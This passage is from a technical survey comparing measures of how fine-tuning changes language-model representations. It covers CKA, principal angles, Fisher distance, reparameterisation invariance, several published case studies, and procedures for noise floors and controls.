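| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains merged | Rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, plus shifts along that direction |
| Linear spaces inside an attention head | Any invertible linear map, in the simplest designs |
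| Feed-forward neurons with ReLU | Reordering neurons and multiplying each by a positive number |

The shifts in LayerNorm models are a problem for CKA. Because LayerNorm subtracts the average over coordinates, later layers never receive the part of the activation vector along (1, 1, …, 1). This part can be arbitrarily large and can vary from input to input without affecting any prediction. It is the counterpart, in real models, of the small network's unread feature. Murphy and Brostow show that the shift does not affect their lens vectors, but it does affect the activations, and therefore CKA and principal angles. The remedy is to subtract each row's average over coordinates before computing either measure, in addition to the usual centring of columns.

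The case for a rotation-invariant measure is weaker inside attention heads. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) identifies these linear parts as the place where a transformer's weights can change continuously without changing its output at all. For example, one can stretch the queries more in some directions than in others and shrink the keys to match. Biases reduce the number of changes that preserve the output, as do rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys before their dot product. Where an uneven stretch does preserve the output, CKA between two versions of the queries can be low even though the network computes the same function, so it is safer to compute CKA on the residual stream.

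### A measurement that depends on arbitrary coordinates

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) proposes a test for any statistic that people interpret as a property of the function a model computes. To pass, the statistic must keep its value under every reparameterisation the architecture allows that leaves the function unchanged.

A common method for choosing the number of principal components fails this test. Parallel analysis shuffles each column of the representation separately, which preserves each coordinate's values but destroys the correlations between coordinates. It keeps only the components with more variance than the shuffled data would produce. Suppose the activations vary along a single direction. If that direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling does not reduce the variance, and the method keeps no components. Now suppose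 a rotation spreads the direction over three coordinates with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The variances of the principal components stay the same, but shuffling now breaks correlations between the coordinates, so with 40 or more inputs and the usual 95% threshold, the method keeps one component.

Karasan measured the effect in five language models, applying five function-preserving changes of coordinates to each. In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the texts, typically by two out of about 39. These changes affected a classifier that used the components to judge whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Its decision changed for a median of 26% of the texts. Repeating the analysis with a new random shuffle and the original coordinates changed none of 1,200 decisions, which rules out chance as the explanation. Two other scores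 that depended only on dot products between activations changed by less than one part in ten million.

This matters for principal-angle drift, which requires a choice of $k$. A researcher who chooses $k$ by parallel analysis could get a different subspace, and so a different angle, just by changing the model's coordinates.

### Coordinates inherited from the base model

Principal angles seem to fail the same test, since the rotated network computes the same function as the original, yet the angle between them is 90°. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the two networks' coordinates correspond.

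Sweeney proves that behaviour alone can never establish which coordinates of two networks correspond. Suppose a rule uses only the functions that networks A and B compute to decide which coordinate of B matches coordinate 17 of A. If someone reorders B's coordinates so that the matching one moves, and adjusts B's weights to compensate, B still computes the same function. The rule therefore returns the same answer, although the correct answer has changed.

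A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so the two can be compared coordinate by coordinate as well as by their behaviour. Sweeney matched coordinates by their activations in several such pairs, and 96.2% to 100% of them matched the coordinate with the same index and sign. The correspondence was specific enough to identify a model's parent. Every coordinate in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its counterpart in its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 91.5% for a sibling of that parent and 0.2% for a model from the previous Qwen generation.

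These inherited coordinates matter when merging models. Sweeney fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one to classify news articles and the other to classify reviews, and averaged their weights. The merged model classified 91% of news articles correctly. When Sweeney first reordered one copy's coordinates and flipped some of their signs, without changing what the copy computed, the merged model's accuracy fell to 27%. Undoing these changes restored it to 91%. Because the changes left the copy's outputs the same, the Fisher distance between the two versions is zero, and comparing outputs would not show that merging would fail.

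There is also a sense in which principal angles do not depend on arbitrary coordinates. Rotating both models in the same way turns $U$ into $Q^\top U$ and $V$ into $Q^\top V$, and

$$(Q^\top U)^\top (Q^\top V) = U^\top Q Q^\top V = U^\top V$$

so every angle stays the same. The initial choice of coordinates is arbitrary, but the fine-tuned model inherits that choice, and the angles measure movement relative to it. In principle, rotating a base model before fine-tuning it with plain gradient descent would give the same angles. With Adam, whose updates depend on the axes, they could differ somewhat.

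Murphy and Brostow point out that normalisation restricts the free coordinate changes within each model but does not align separately trained models with each other. The remaining differences between models are not only rotations. In their steering-vector transfers, letting the rotation also adjust for each model's variance along different axes raised the correlation of side effects from 0.72 to 0.77, almost the 0.78 of an unrestricted linear map. The difference beyond rotation is therefore mainly uneven scale.

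### Would harder tasks make the choice unimportant?

Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no more neurons than they need, and an affine map relates their representations at two successive layers, then their individual neurons must also match, up to order and scale. Loose and strict measures of similarity would then agree, so the choice between them would matter less.

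The argument relies on the nonlinear function between the layers. A ReLU neuron's output is zero until its input becomes positive and then rises linearly, so its response has a kink at a particular set of inputs. An affine map cannot remove a kink or move it to other inputs. If an affine map still relates the two networks' representations after the ReLU, the kinks must be in the same places, so the neurons correspond. This holds only for neurons whose kinks occur within the task's inputs and affect the next layer, and harder tasks require more such neurons.

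The small network violates these conditions. The rotation is possible because no nonlinear function acts on the features, and the shrinkage is possible because the task does not need the first feature. The added term contributes nothing on the probe set, and the sign flip changes the network's answers.

Fine-tuned language models are unlikely to satisfy the conditions either. A base model and its fine-tuned version usually serve different objectives, and large models contain many parts whose removal has little effect on performance. The theorem also establishes when two networks are equivalent, while someone who fine-tunes a model usually knows that it has changed and wants to know how much. Measures that identify the same networks as unchanged can still rank two real changes differently.

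### Canonical for a stated question

Klabunde and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations that leave two representations equivalent, and that these transformations depend on the context. Rotation is harmless in most hidden layers, but not in word embeddings built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". They also warn against using measures designed for hidden layers on outputs, because any measure that ignores the order of coordinates treats two models as equivalent even when each is certain of a different class. The sign flip shows that the same problem can occur in the layer before the output.

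A measure can therefore be canonical only for a specific question. Suppose a company wants to know how much fine-tuning changed its chatbot's next-token predictions on the messages that customers send. The prompts are then those messages, weighted by how often they are sent, the outcomes are the tokens, and internal changes do not count. By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher metric is the only local measure of small changes in this case, up to a constant factor. The company still has to decide how to combine the results across messages, for example as an average or as the share above some threshold.

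Predicting whether old steering vectors will still work requires a different measure. A rotation of the residual stream would leave them pointing in the wrong directions, so the measure must be sensitive to rotation. This rules out Fisher distance. Principal angles are sensitive to it, but they cover only the main directions of activity, and a steering vector may lie outside those.

Questions about how a layer arranges its inputs leave more freedom in choosing a measure. If rotations do not matter, the similarity matrix $XX^\top$ contains everything that does, because two representations of the same width have the same similarity matrix exactly when one is a rotation of the other. Any measure that compares the two models' similarity matrices therefore ignores rotations. CKA and Procrustes distance both do this, but they give different weight to low-variance components. A researcher choosing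 between them has to decide how much those components matter for the question, because invariance to rotation does not determine it.

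## What the measures report on real fine-tuned models

No published study appears to apply CKA, principal angles, Fisher distance and Jacobian alignment to the same base and fine-tuned models. Researchers usually pick one or two and add other measures. For example, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses principal angles, CKA and the cosine similarity of individual features. A CKA score from one study and an angle from another may differ because of the models, the probe texts or the training, so the useful comparisons are between measures within a single study.

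### Agreement about which layers change most

Billa made the broadest comparison, covering 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models, including transformers, a state-space model and a recurrent network. At each of seven depths, Billa computed the Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA between the representations before and after training, then fitted a straight line through the seven values. A positive slope means the representations change more towards the output.

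Billa made 190 runs on the nine smaller models under five versions of ordinary training, including LoRA and training with the lower half of the network frozen. Both slopes were positive in 189 runs and negative in the other, a run of the code model CodeGen (−0.03 and −0.02), so the two slopes had the same sign in every run. Procrustes slopes were also positive in all 12 runs under ordinary training on six larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

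CKA and Procrustes distance can give slopes of the same sign but differ on how concentrated the change is. Halving a small change halves the Procrustes distance but divides 1 − CKA by about four, so a layer that moves a tenth as far as the last one contributes about a hundredth as much to the CKA total. By CKA, the last layer accounts for 98% of the change in GPT-2 and 41% in BERT-base. Taking the square root of each layer's 1 − CKA value gives a rough estimate of the last layer's share under Procrustes distance, about 76% for GPT-2 and 28% for BERT-base. This difference could affect how many layers someone decides to freeze.

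An experimental control mattered more than the choice between the two measures. Layers near the output usually receive larger updates, so the pattern might come from the training procedure rather than the network itself. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update, after every training step, to a thousandth of the size of that layer's weights. The table gives some of the resulting Procrustes slopes. SimCSE, a contrastive objective, trains a model to give similar representations to two noisy versions of the same sentence.

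| Model | Training objective | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Predict masked words | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OPT-125m | Predict the next token | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| OPT-125m | SimCSE | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | SimCSE | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160m | Predict the next token | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CodeGen-350M | Predict the next token | 0.27 | 0.16 |

In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, each layer's attention part passes its result to the feed-forward part. The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training objective. In Pythia and CodeGen, the two parts process the same input in parallel, and the slope stayed clearly positive in only 2 of 8 combinations. The difference between designs did not persist at larger scale, where Pythia-1.4B had a slope of 0.27 with equalised updates and OPT-1.3B had 0.10.

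According to Billa, contrastive objectives give the early layers of these models almost no gradient, so the control fills those layers with noise when it scales their updates up to full size. If a slope vanishes under the control, this noise may be part of the reason, along with the removal of the late layers' advantage.

The choice of measure affected one of Billa's secondary results. Billa tested whether slopes are steeper when the new objective is less like the original, comparing objectives by their last-layer gradients. The correlation between gradient distance and slope was positive in eight of nine models with Procrustes distance and in all nine with cosine distance, because two of CodeGen's objectives swapped order. CodeGen's slopes were all within 0.064 of one another, so a small difference in the measure was enough to reverse its result.

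Measures also tend to agree when some changes are much bigger than others. *SliceFine* (2025) reports both a low KL divergence and a high CKA after training on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task. In *The Geometric Canary* (2026), which added noise of increasing strength to 15 language models, CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the loss of accuracy almost equally well. More noise raises any reasonable measure of change, so this agreement is weak evidence that the measures would agree when comparing two fine-tuning methods with effects of similar size. Some measures disagree even across ordinary fine-tuning runs. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), CKA and the shift in the model's embeddings had a consistent relation to retained ability, but the relation between attention drift and retained ability changed sign between groups of models.

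### Disagreement about how much changed

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained a large Qwen model on seven tasks in succession, each on the word forms of a different language. Wu compared three methods: updating only a memory table indexed by short sequences of tokens, training a single LoRA adapter throughout, and training a new adapter for each task and merging it into the weights. Wu then compared the activations entering the output head with those of the base model, on mathematics and code problems unrelated to the training. In the table, "relative change" is the typical distance an activation vector moved, divided by the typical length of the original.

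| Probe texts | What was trained | Relative change | Mean cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Memory table | 26% | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | One adapter throughout | 97% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | A new adapter per task | 64% | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Code | Memory table | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Code | One adapter throughout | 39% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Code | A new adapter per task | 35% | 0.94 | 0.91 |

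On code, all three measures ranked the methods in the same order. On mathematics, the single adapter changed the model most when measured by relative change and cosine, but the series of new adapters changed it most when measured by CKA. The rankings differ partly because the single adapter shortened the activations by 17% overall, and CKA is not affected by overall scaling, rotation or a shared shift.

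Wu prefers the direct comparison because training left the output head frozen, so rotating the activations that enter it changes the predictions. None of these figures shows whether the change did harm. The single adapter moved the mathematics activations furthest, but it also improved the model's predictions of the reference solutions the most. Each method had only one training run, so the order of the two adapters on mathematics could be partly due to chance.

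The first row of the table has a cosine of 0.97 and a CKA of only 0.63. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that a rotation has the opposite effect, lowering the cosine but not CKA. A high cosine with a low CKA can arise when all the activations share a large average. Suppose every activation vector is the sum of a common vector of length 5 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the input. If fine-tuning replaced every input-specific part with an unrelated one, the cosine between old and new activations would still be 25/26, or 0.96. CKA subtracts the average first, so it would compare only the input-specific parts and show that they were unrelated. A few outliers can have a similar effect, as in Davari and colleagues' experiments. In Wu's first row, the median mathematics problem moved by 13% and the top 5% moved by at least 58%.

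In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The cosine similarity between activations before and after training never fell below 0.960. Chopra then used sparse autoencoders to break both sets of activations into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as computer code or polite greetings. In the largest autoencoders, which had 262,144 features, the cosine similarity between feature strengths before and after training fell as low as 0.557.

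| Task (after training) | Layer 7: raw / features | Layer 13: raw / features | Layer 22: raw / features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

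Chopra concludes that meaning changed substantially even though the activations look stable. However, the raw cosine makes the change in the activations look smaller than it is. Wu's study gives a formula for this. If a vector keeps its length and its cosine with the original is $c$, it has moved by $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ of that length. At a cosine of 0.96, the vector has therefore moved by 28% of its length, or turned by 16 degrees. Chopra also did not centre the activations, so a large shared average could account for much of the similarity.

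The autoencoder may also make the change look bigger. It sets every feature whose strength is below a threshold to zero, so a small movement across the threshold switches a feature on or off. Suppose the threshold is 1, ten features have a strength of 1.1 and four have a strength of 0.9. Fine-tuning lowers four of the ten to 0.9 and raises the other four to 1.1. Before thresholding, the cosine between the old and new strengths is 0.99. After thresholding, ten features are active in each version but only six are active in both, so the cosine is 0.60. The autoencoder learned its thresholds from the base model, so they may not suit the fine-tuned one.

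To separate the two explanations, one could move the base model's activations by the same distance in random directions and pass them through the autoencoder. If the feature cosine also fell to about 0.56, the low figure would mostly be a property of the autoencoder. Chopra does not report this control. Chopra did push the base activations along the main directions of the real change and count how many features switched, but used the counts to identify the affected features.

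Some evidence suggests that the feature cosine carries information that the raw cosine doesn't. At layer 22, the raw cosine suggests that learning to refuse changed the model slightly less than learning to call tools (0.980 against 0.976), but the feature cosine suggests that it changed the model far more (0.707 against 0.873). If the feature cosine only magnified differences in the raw cosine, it would have ranked the two tasks in the same order. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chopra tested each model on texts from its own task and had only 13 test examples for tool calling. The two measures agree on which layer changed most for all four tasks.

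### Disagreement about what kind of change occurred

In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several aspects of the representations in two main pairs of models. The first pair was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by supervised fine-tuning of the Qwen model on worked reasoning. The second was that DeepSeek model and a version of it that Nvidia trained for a long time with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They used the tokens of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems as probe inputs.

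CKA stayed high after reinforcement learning and dropped after supervised fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues also measured whether each token kept its nearest neighbours. For each token, they listed the $k$ tokens with the most similar activations in each model, then divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Pair of models | Overlap, 5 neighbours | Overlap, 10 neighbours | Overlap, 50 neighbours |
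|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Before and after reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

An overlap of 0.48 means that a token kept between six and seven of its ten nearest neighbours, so reinforcement learning replaced about a third of them. CKA, however, showed almost no change in the arrangement of tokens. The two results are compatible because CKA depends mostly on a few high-variance directions, while small differences determine which of several very similar tokens is nearest.

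Small changes can also alter neighbour lists. If two tokens have similarities of 0.900 and 0.899 to a third, almost any change can swap their order. We would need to know the overlap after a change known to be trivial before interpreting 0.48 as a reorganisation. The contrast between the two kinds of training is more reliable because both pairs were tested the same way, but the pairs also differ in their training data and in how much training had to change the model.

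Chan and colleagues correlated each coordinate with the same coordinate in the other model. The correlations were weak after supervised fine-tuning and much higher after reinforcement learning, although the long reinforcement-learning run lowered them more than shorter runs did. Sweeney found that every coordinate of the same DeepSeek model still matched its counterpart in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but that test only required the counterpart to be the best match. A coordinate can therefore pass even when its values have changed a great deal. For example, one whose correlation with its counterpart has fallen to 0.3 passes if its correlations with all the others are lower.

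Chan and colleagues trained base and reasoning models in the same way to produce text embeddings, single vectors that represent a text for search and comparison. In four pairs, starting from the model trained with reinforcement learning instead of its base changed the average score on a large multilingual benchmark by at most 0.2 points. In another pair, where the reasoning model came from supervised fine-tuning, the score fell by 12 points. CKA would have been a better guide to these scores than neighbour overlap. During the embedding training, CKA between the DeepSeek model and its reinforcement-learned version rose, which indicates that the two became more alike, while their overlap at 50 neighbours fell from 0.58 to 0.53, which indicates the opposite.

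Even with a single measure, changing the probe texts can produce a disagreement as large as any of these. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to translate from English into different languages. At layer 36, CKA between these models was often above 0.95 on the English source text, but on target-language text it was sometimes below 0.20. A researcher who used only English probes would have concluded that the models were nearly interchangeable.

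In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning gives a behaviour a new internal basis or uses the old one differently. They studied repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop, and sycophancy, in which it agrees with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they selected a small set of feed-forward neurons whose activity predicted it, then found the main directions of variation among those neurons. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

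The mean principal angle between the subspaces before and after training was 25° for supervised fine-tuning and 7.6° for DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behaviour, while preference training mostly reweights it.

They also projected the fine-tuned activations onto the base model's subspace and measured how well examples with and without the behaviour separated there. The retained share, shown here with the angles, is that separation divided by the separation in the fine-tuned model's own subspace.

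| Training | Behaviour and direction | Mean angle | Separation retained in base coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | More repetition | 27.8° | 94% |
| Supervised | Less repetition | 25.8° | 94% |
| Supervised | More sycophancy | 24.7° | 97% |
| Supervised | Less sycophancy | 22.0° | 81% |
| DPO | All four | 3.6° to 10.1° | 100% to 110% |
| Supervised, then DPO | More repetition | 36.1° | 90% |
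| Supervised, then DPO | Less repetition | 35.2° | 71% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the old coordinates retained between 81% and 97% of the separation. By this test, "rewriting" is too strong a word, at least for the first three rows. The angles also do not predict the retained share, since the supervised run with the smallest angle lost the most separation. Principal angles count all the chosen directions equally, so they can be large even when the directions that separate the behaviour have hardly moved.

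The gap between the two training methods may also reflect how much each one changed the behaviour. On one of the study's two behaviour measures, the models trained for more and for less sycophancy scored 0.89 and 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning, but 0.37 and 0.34 after DPO. If DPO barely changed the behaviour, a small angle is unsurprising and only weak evidence that preference training works through a different mechanism. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints where both methods had changed the behaviour equally.

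### Internal change and output change

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports large internal changes in models whose behaviour seemed to stay the same. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points by connecting all pairs closer than some distance and gradually increasing that distance. As the distance grows, clusters merge, and loops appear and then fill in. The distances at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears summarise the cloud's shape.

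The team used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on conversations chosen for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At each checkpoint, they recorded the activations at the last token of 750 prompts. Most of the change in the shape of the activations came early in training. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, the change was more concentrated early in training than it would have been with the checkpoints in random order. The three models without earlier instruction training refused 2% to 3% of harmful requests throughout. Only Phi-3, which was already instruction-tuned, changed noticeably, with refusal rates rising to between 8% and 40%.

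The contrast between internal and external change is partly due to the choice of output measure. A refusal rate records only one kind of reply, so it misses other changes in the text. Malhotra and colleagues also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token predictions of successive checkpoints, and found that these models' outputs did change. Fisher distance is closely related to this divergence for small changes, so it would also have shown the change in outputs. The remaining contrast is in timing, as the fastest change in shape came no later than the fastest change in output, and in several cases slightly earlier.

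Persistent homology depends only on the shape of the cloud of activations, while CKA also depends on which input produced each point. Swapping the activations of a harmful request and a harmless one would therefore leave the persistent homology result unchanged. But persistent homology can detect changes that simpler summaries miss. The average position, total variance and mean distance between points all changed during the early burst, then quickly settled, while the arrangement of loops kept changing.

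Blackwell makes a stronger claim about internal and output change in *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, a blog post on 12 LoRA runs with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Blackwell measured output change with KL divergence and internal change with a crosscoder, which learns one set of sparse features to describe two models together. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

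| Training text | Internal change by crosscoder | Output change by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340 | 0.48 |
| Seneca's letters | 100 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 77 | 0.72 |
| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 40 | 1.41 |

The text that changed the features most changed the output least, and vice versa. The rank correlation was −0.80, but with only four points, a correlation that low or lower would occur one time in six even if the two rankings were unrelated. It therefore can't support Blackwell's conclusion that internal and output change work against each other at this scale. Across all 12 runs the correlation was +0.71, although that figure combines models of different sizes, and larger models tended to score higher on both measures.

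In Blackwell's results, late-layer CKA showed more change for Alpaca than for any other text, which agrees with KL divergence and contradicts the crosscoder. In the middle layers, CKA agreed moderately with the crosscoder, with a correlation of 0.62. Since two internal measures disagree about the same layers, the main disagreement is not necessarily between the inside of the model and its output. An auditor who had used late-layer CKA would have picked out the model whose behaviour changed most.

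When Blackwell forced the features that the crosscoder had identified in the Alpaca model back towards their base-model values, part of the change in output disappeared. Doing the same to randomly chosen features had no such effect. So even when the total internal change is small, it can include the few features that alter the model's replies.

### Changed layers and important layers

A layer that changes a lot during fine-tuning is not necessarily the one that matters most for the task. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tested this on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. All four were fully fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task.

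To find the important parts of a model, the study treats it as a graph in which attention heads and feed-forward layers send their outputs to later ones. It runs each input again with the crucial information masked, for example by removing the words that express a sentiment. For each connection, it multiplies the resulting change in activation by the gradient of the task score, which estimates how much the score would drop if only that connection carried the masked signal. Keeping only the 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90% of each model's performance. Replacing the signals on those connections damaged performance far more than replacing the signals on the same number of random connections.

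These connections clustered in particular layers, and their locations were largely uncorrelated with where fine-tuning changed the model most. CKA showed most of the change in the later layers, while the location of changes in attention patterns varied with the model and the task. Someone using CKA alone to decide which layers to study or protect would therefore have missed many of the parts that the task depends on.

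The importance scores are computed from the fine-tuned model alone, so they measure how much the task depends on each part of the model, not whether fine-tuning changed that part. An attention head that already found the relevant words before fine-tuning can be essential to the task even if it stays the same. The gradient used in these scores is a row of a Jacobian. Comparing it between the base and fine-tuned models would show whether fine-tuning made the task more dependent on that head, but the study did not make this comparison.

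How large the attention changes appear also depends on the measure. The average KL divergence between attention patterns was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and at most about 1 in Llama-2-7B. The study interprets this as a sign that larger models need smaller changes. Attention weights sum to 1, so one could use the Fisher–Rao distance instead. Unlike KL divergence, it has an upper limit, so the gap between the two models would probably look smaller.

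In *SPINAL*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) use a Fisher–Rao distance and conclude that DPO acts mainly on the last ten or so layers. They examined models from the Phi-2, Gemma, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen families. At every layer, they passed the activations straight through the output head to get a provisional prediction of the next token. They then computed the Fisher–Rao distance between consecutive layers' predictions and summed these distances over the final layers. They report that the distances are smaller in models trained with DPO, so the predictions settle more smoothly.

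This length describes a path through one model, whereas Fisher distance compares two models. Suppose there are two possible answers. Over the final layers, the base model's probability for the first answer rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7, while the fine-tuned model's falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.3. Both paths have a length of 0.41, so comparing lengths shows no change. But the models favour opposite answers, and the Fisher distance between their final predictions is 0.82. Conversely, two models can reach the same prediction by paths of different lengths.

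SPINAL's other main quantity, an exponent called $\alpha$, describes how fast the singular values of a layer's activations decline. The study defines it in two contradictory ways, with the $k$-th singular value falling as $k^{-\alpha}$ in one and as $k^{-1/\alpha}$ in the other. A rise in $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 means that variance has become concentrated in fewer directions under the first definition, but that it has spread over more under the second. Das and colleagues interpret the rise they find in the final layers as concentration, which is correct only under the first definition.

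The evidence that DPO acts mainly on the final layers has further weaknesses. The summary score adds up changes over only the last ten layers, so a high score does not show that earlier layers changed less. A comparison of $\alpha$ at all depths in one Llama model does show the largest differences near the end. Replacing the top layers of Phi-2 with random ones lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.31, but this would disrupt the predictions of almost any model, whatever DPO had done to it.

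Between 56% and 64% of the squared gradient during DPO fell on the last ten layers, which Das and colleagues count as part of the signature of preference training. Billa's control removes this imbalance, and in several small models that also eliminated the concentration of change near the output. Billa's runs did not include preference training, so it remains open whether DPO would still change the final layers most if every layer received updates of the same relative size.

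## Running a comparison and checking that the measure works

A CKA of 0.97 between a base model and its fine-tuned version might reflect a real change or only the randomness of training. To tell which, we need to know what value the same procedure gives when nothing of interest has changed. A sound comparison starts with stating the question and picking a measure whose invariances suit it. The next steps, in order, are to choose the probe inputs, layers and tokens, establish a noise floor, run controls, test the measure against behaviour, and report every choice.

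### From question to measure

To choose a measure, a researcher needs to specify the kind of change, the inputs and the standard of comparison. "How much did the model change?" is too vague. A more specific question is whether fine-tuning on medical notes changed how the middle layers arrange everyday requests by more than the difference between two runs of the same training. A measure that ignores rotation will do here, because the question is about how the inputs are arranged relative to each other.

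| Question | Measure to start with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do the models predict different text on these prompts? | Fisher distance, or KL divergence for whole replies | The prompts never trigger the change |
| Does a layer still arrange the inputs in the same way? | Debiased CKA, with Procrustes distance alongside | The change is in low-variance components |
| Did the main directions of activity turn? | Principal angles | There is no clear gap in variance at the chosen $k$ |
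| Will the base model's steering vectors still work? | Direct difference in activations, then a trial of the vectors | The models no longer share coordinates |
| Does the model respond differently to small changes? | Jacobian alignment, with the ratio of sizes | The gradients are noisy or close to zero |
| Did the model lose an ability? | A test of that ability | The test covers too little of it |

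### Probe inputs, layers and tokens

The choice of probe inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images with text, and measured how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed. Fine-tuning changed 67% of the neighbours for images from the training data, but only 29% for general photographs. Two probe sets are therefore useful, one that resembles the fine-tuning data and one that represents the uses that should stay the same, with results reported separately for each.

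Both models must also receive the same tokens. Fine-tuned chat models usually come with a template that adds markers around each user and assistant message, and many base models have none. If each model gets its own format, the score mixes the effect of training with the effect of different text.

The next choice is how to turn the tokens of each text into one row of the representation. The last token suits questions about the next prediction, because the model predicts from that position. Averaging over all tokens summarises the whole text, but many language models have far larger activations at the first token than anywhere else, which can distort the comparison. Suppose the activation vector has a length of 1,000 at the first token and about 10 at the others. The first token then contributes a vector of length 100 to the average of a 10-token text, but only 25 to the average of a 40-token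 text. The largest principal component would mostly reflect text length in both models, so CKA would be high almost regardless of what fine-tuning did. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this problem.

Picking a layer after seeing the results exaggerates the change. If noise makes the scores of 32 layers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score will be about 0.02 above its true value on average. Neighbouring layers tend to vary together, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. Naming the layer in advance or reporting all of them avoids the problem.

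### Noise floors from repeated runs and split halves

The simplest way to measure the noise floor is to run the same model twice with different batch sizes, which changes only the rounding. Number formats can also produce patterns that look like findings. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) examined a report that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. In its experiments, the cause was the 16-bit format bfloat16, in which an update too small to reach the next available number has no effect. Repeating the training with 32-bit numbers gave the same performance but left no weights unchanged.

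Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds gives a more demanding floor. The seeds change the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. Suppose two runs each end at a raw distance of 0.30 from the base model and 0.20 from each other. Each run's change is a shared part $s$ plus a part $r$ specific to that run, and if the runs are independent, the squared lengths add on average:

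$$d_{\text{base, run}}^2 = s^2 + r^2, \qquad d_{\text{run, run}}^2 = 2r^2$$

Here $r^2$ is 0.02, so $s^2$ is 0.07 and the shared change is about 0.26. If the runs had been 0.42 apart, the shared change would have been zero, and the whole distance from the base model would have been due to the choice of seed. This calculation needs more than two runs to be reliable.

Fine-tuning the base model on text it generated itself, with the same optimiser and number of steps, shows how far the model moves when there is nothing to learn, which repeated seeds don't show. The model already fits this text as well as possible, so the average gradient is zero and any movement comes from random variation between batches. This movement can be considerable, because Adam rescales even small gradients to steps of ordinary size.

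Comparing results from random halves of the probe set shows how much they depend on the choice of inputs. For CKA, one splits the inputs at random into two halves, computes the score on each, and repeats this with other random splits. The bootstrap is unsuitable here because it draws inputs with replacement, so the same input can appear more than once. Pairs of identical inputs raise the score in the same way as the diagonal of the similarity matrix.

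For principal angles, one can also compare the base model with itself by computing one subspace from each half of the inputs. If these angles average 12°, then an angle of 12° between the base model on one half and the fine-tuned model on the other is no evidence of change. This baseline is too strict when both models process the same inputs, because their subspaces then share most of the sampling error.

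### Shuffled inputs

Shuffling the rows of one representation breaks the link between the two models' activations for each input, so it gives the score for unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a general correction for any similarity score. They shuffle 200 times and sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the observed one. The 191st lowest of these 201 scores becomes the threshold $\tau$, which unrelated representations exceed at most 5% of the time. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated version is

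$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. For CKA, the result is close to the debiased estimator's, but this method doesn't require a new derivation for each measure.

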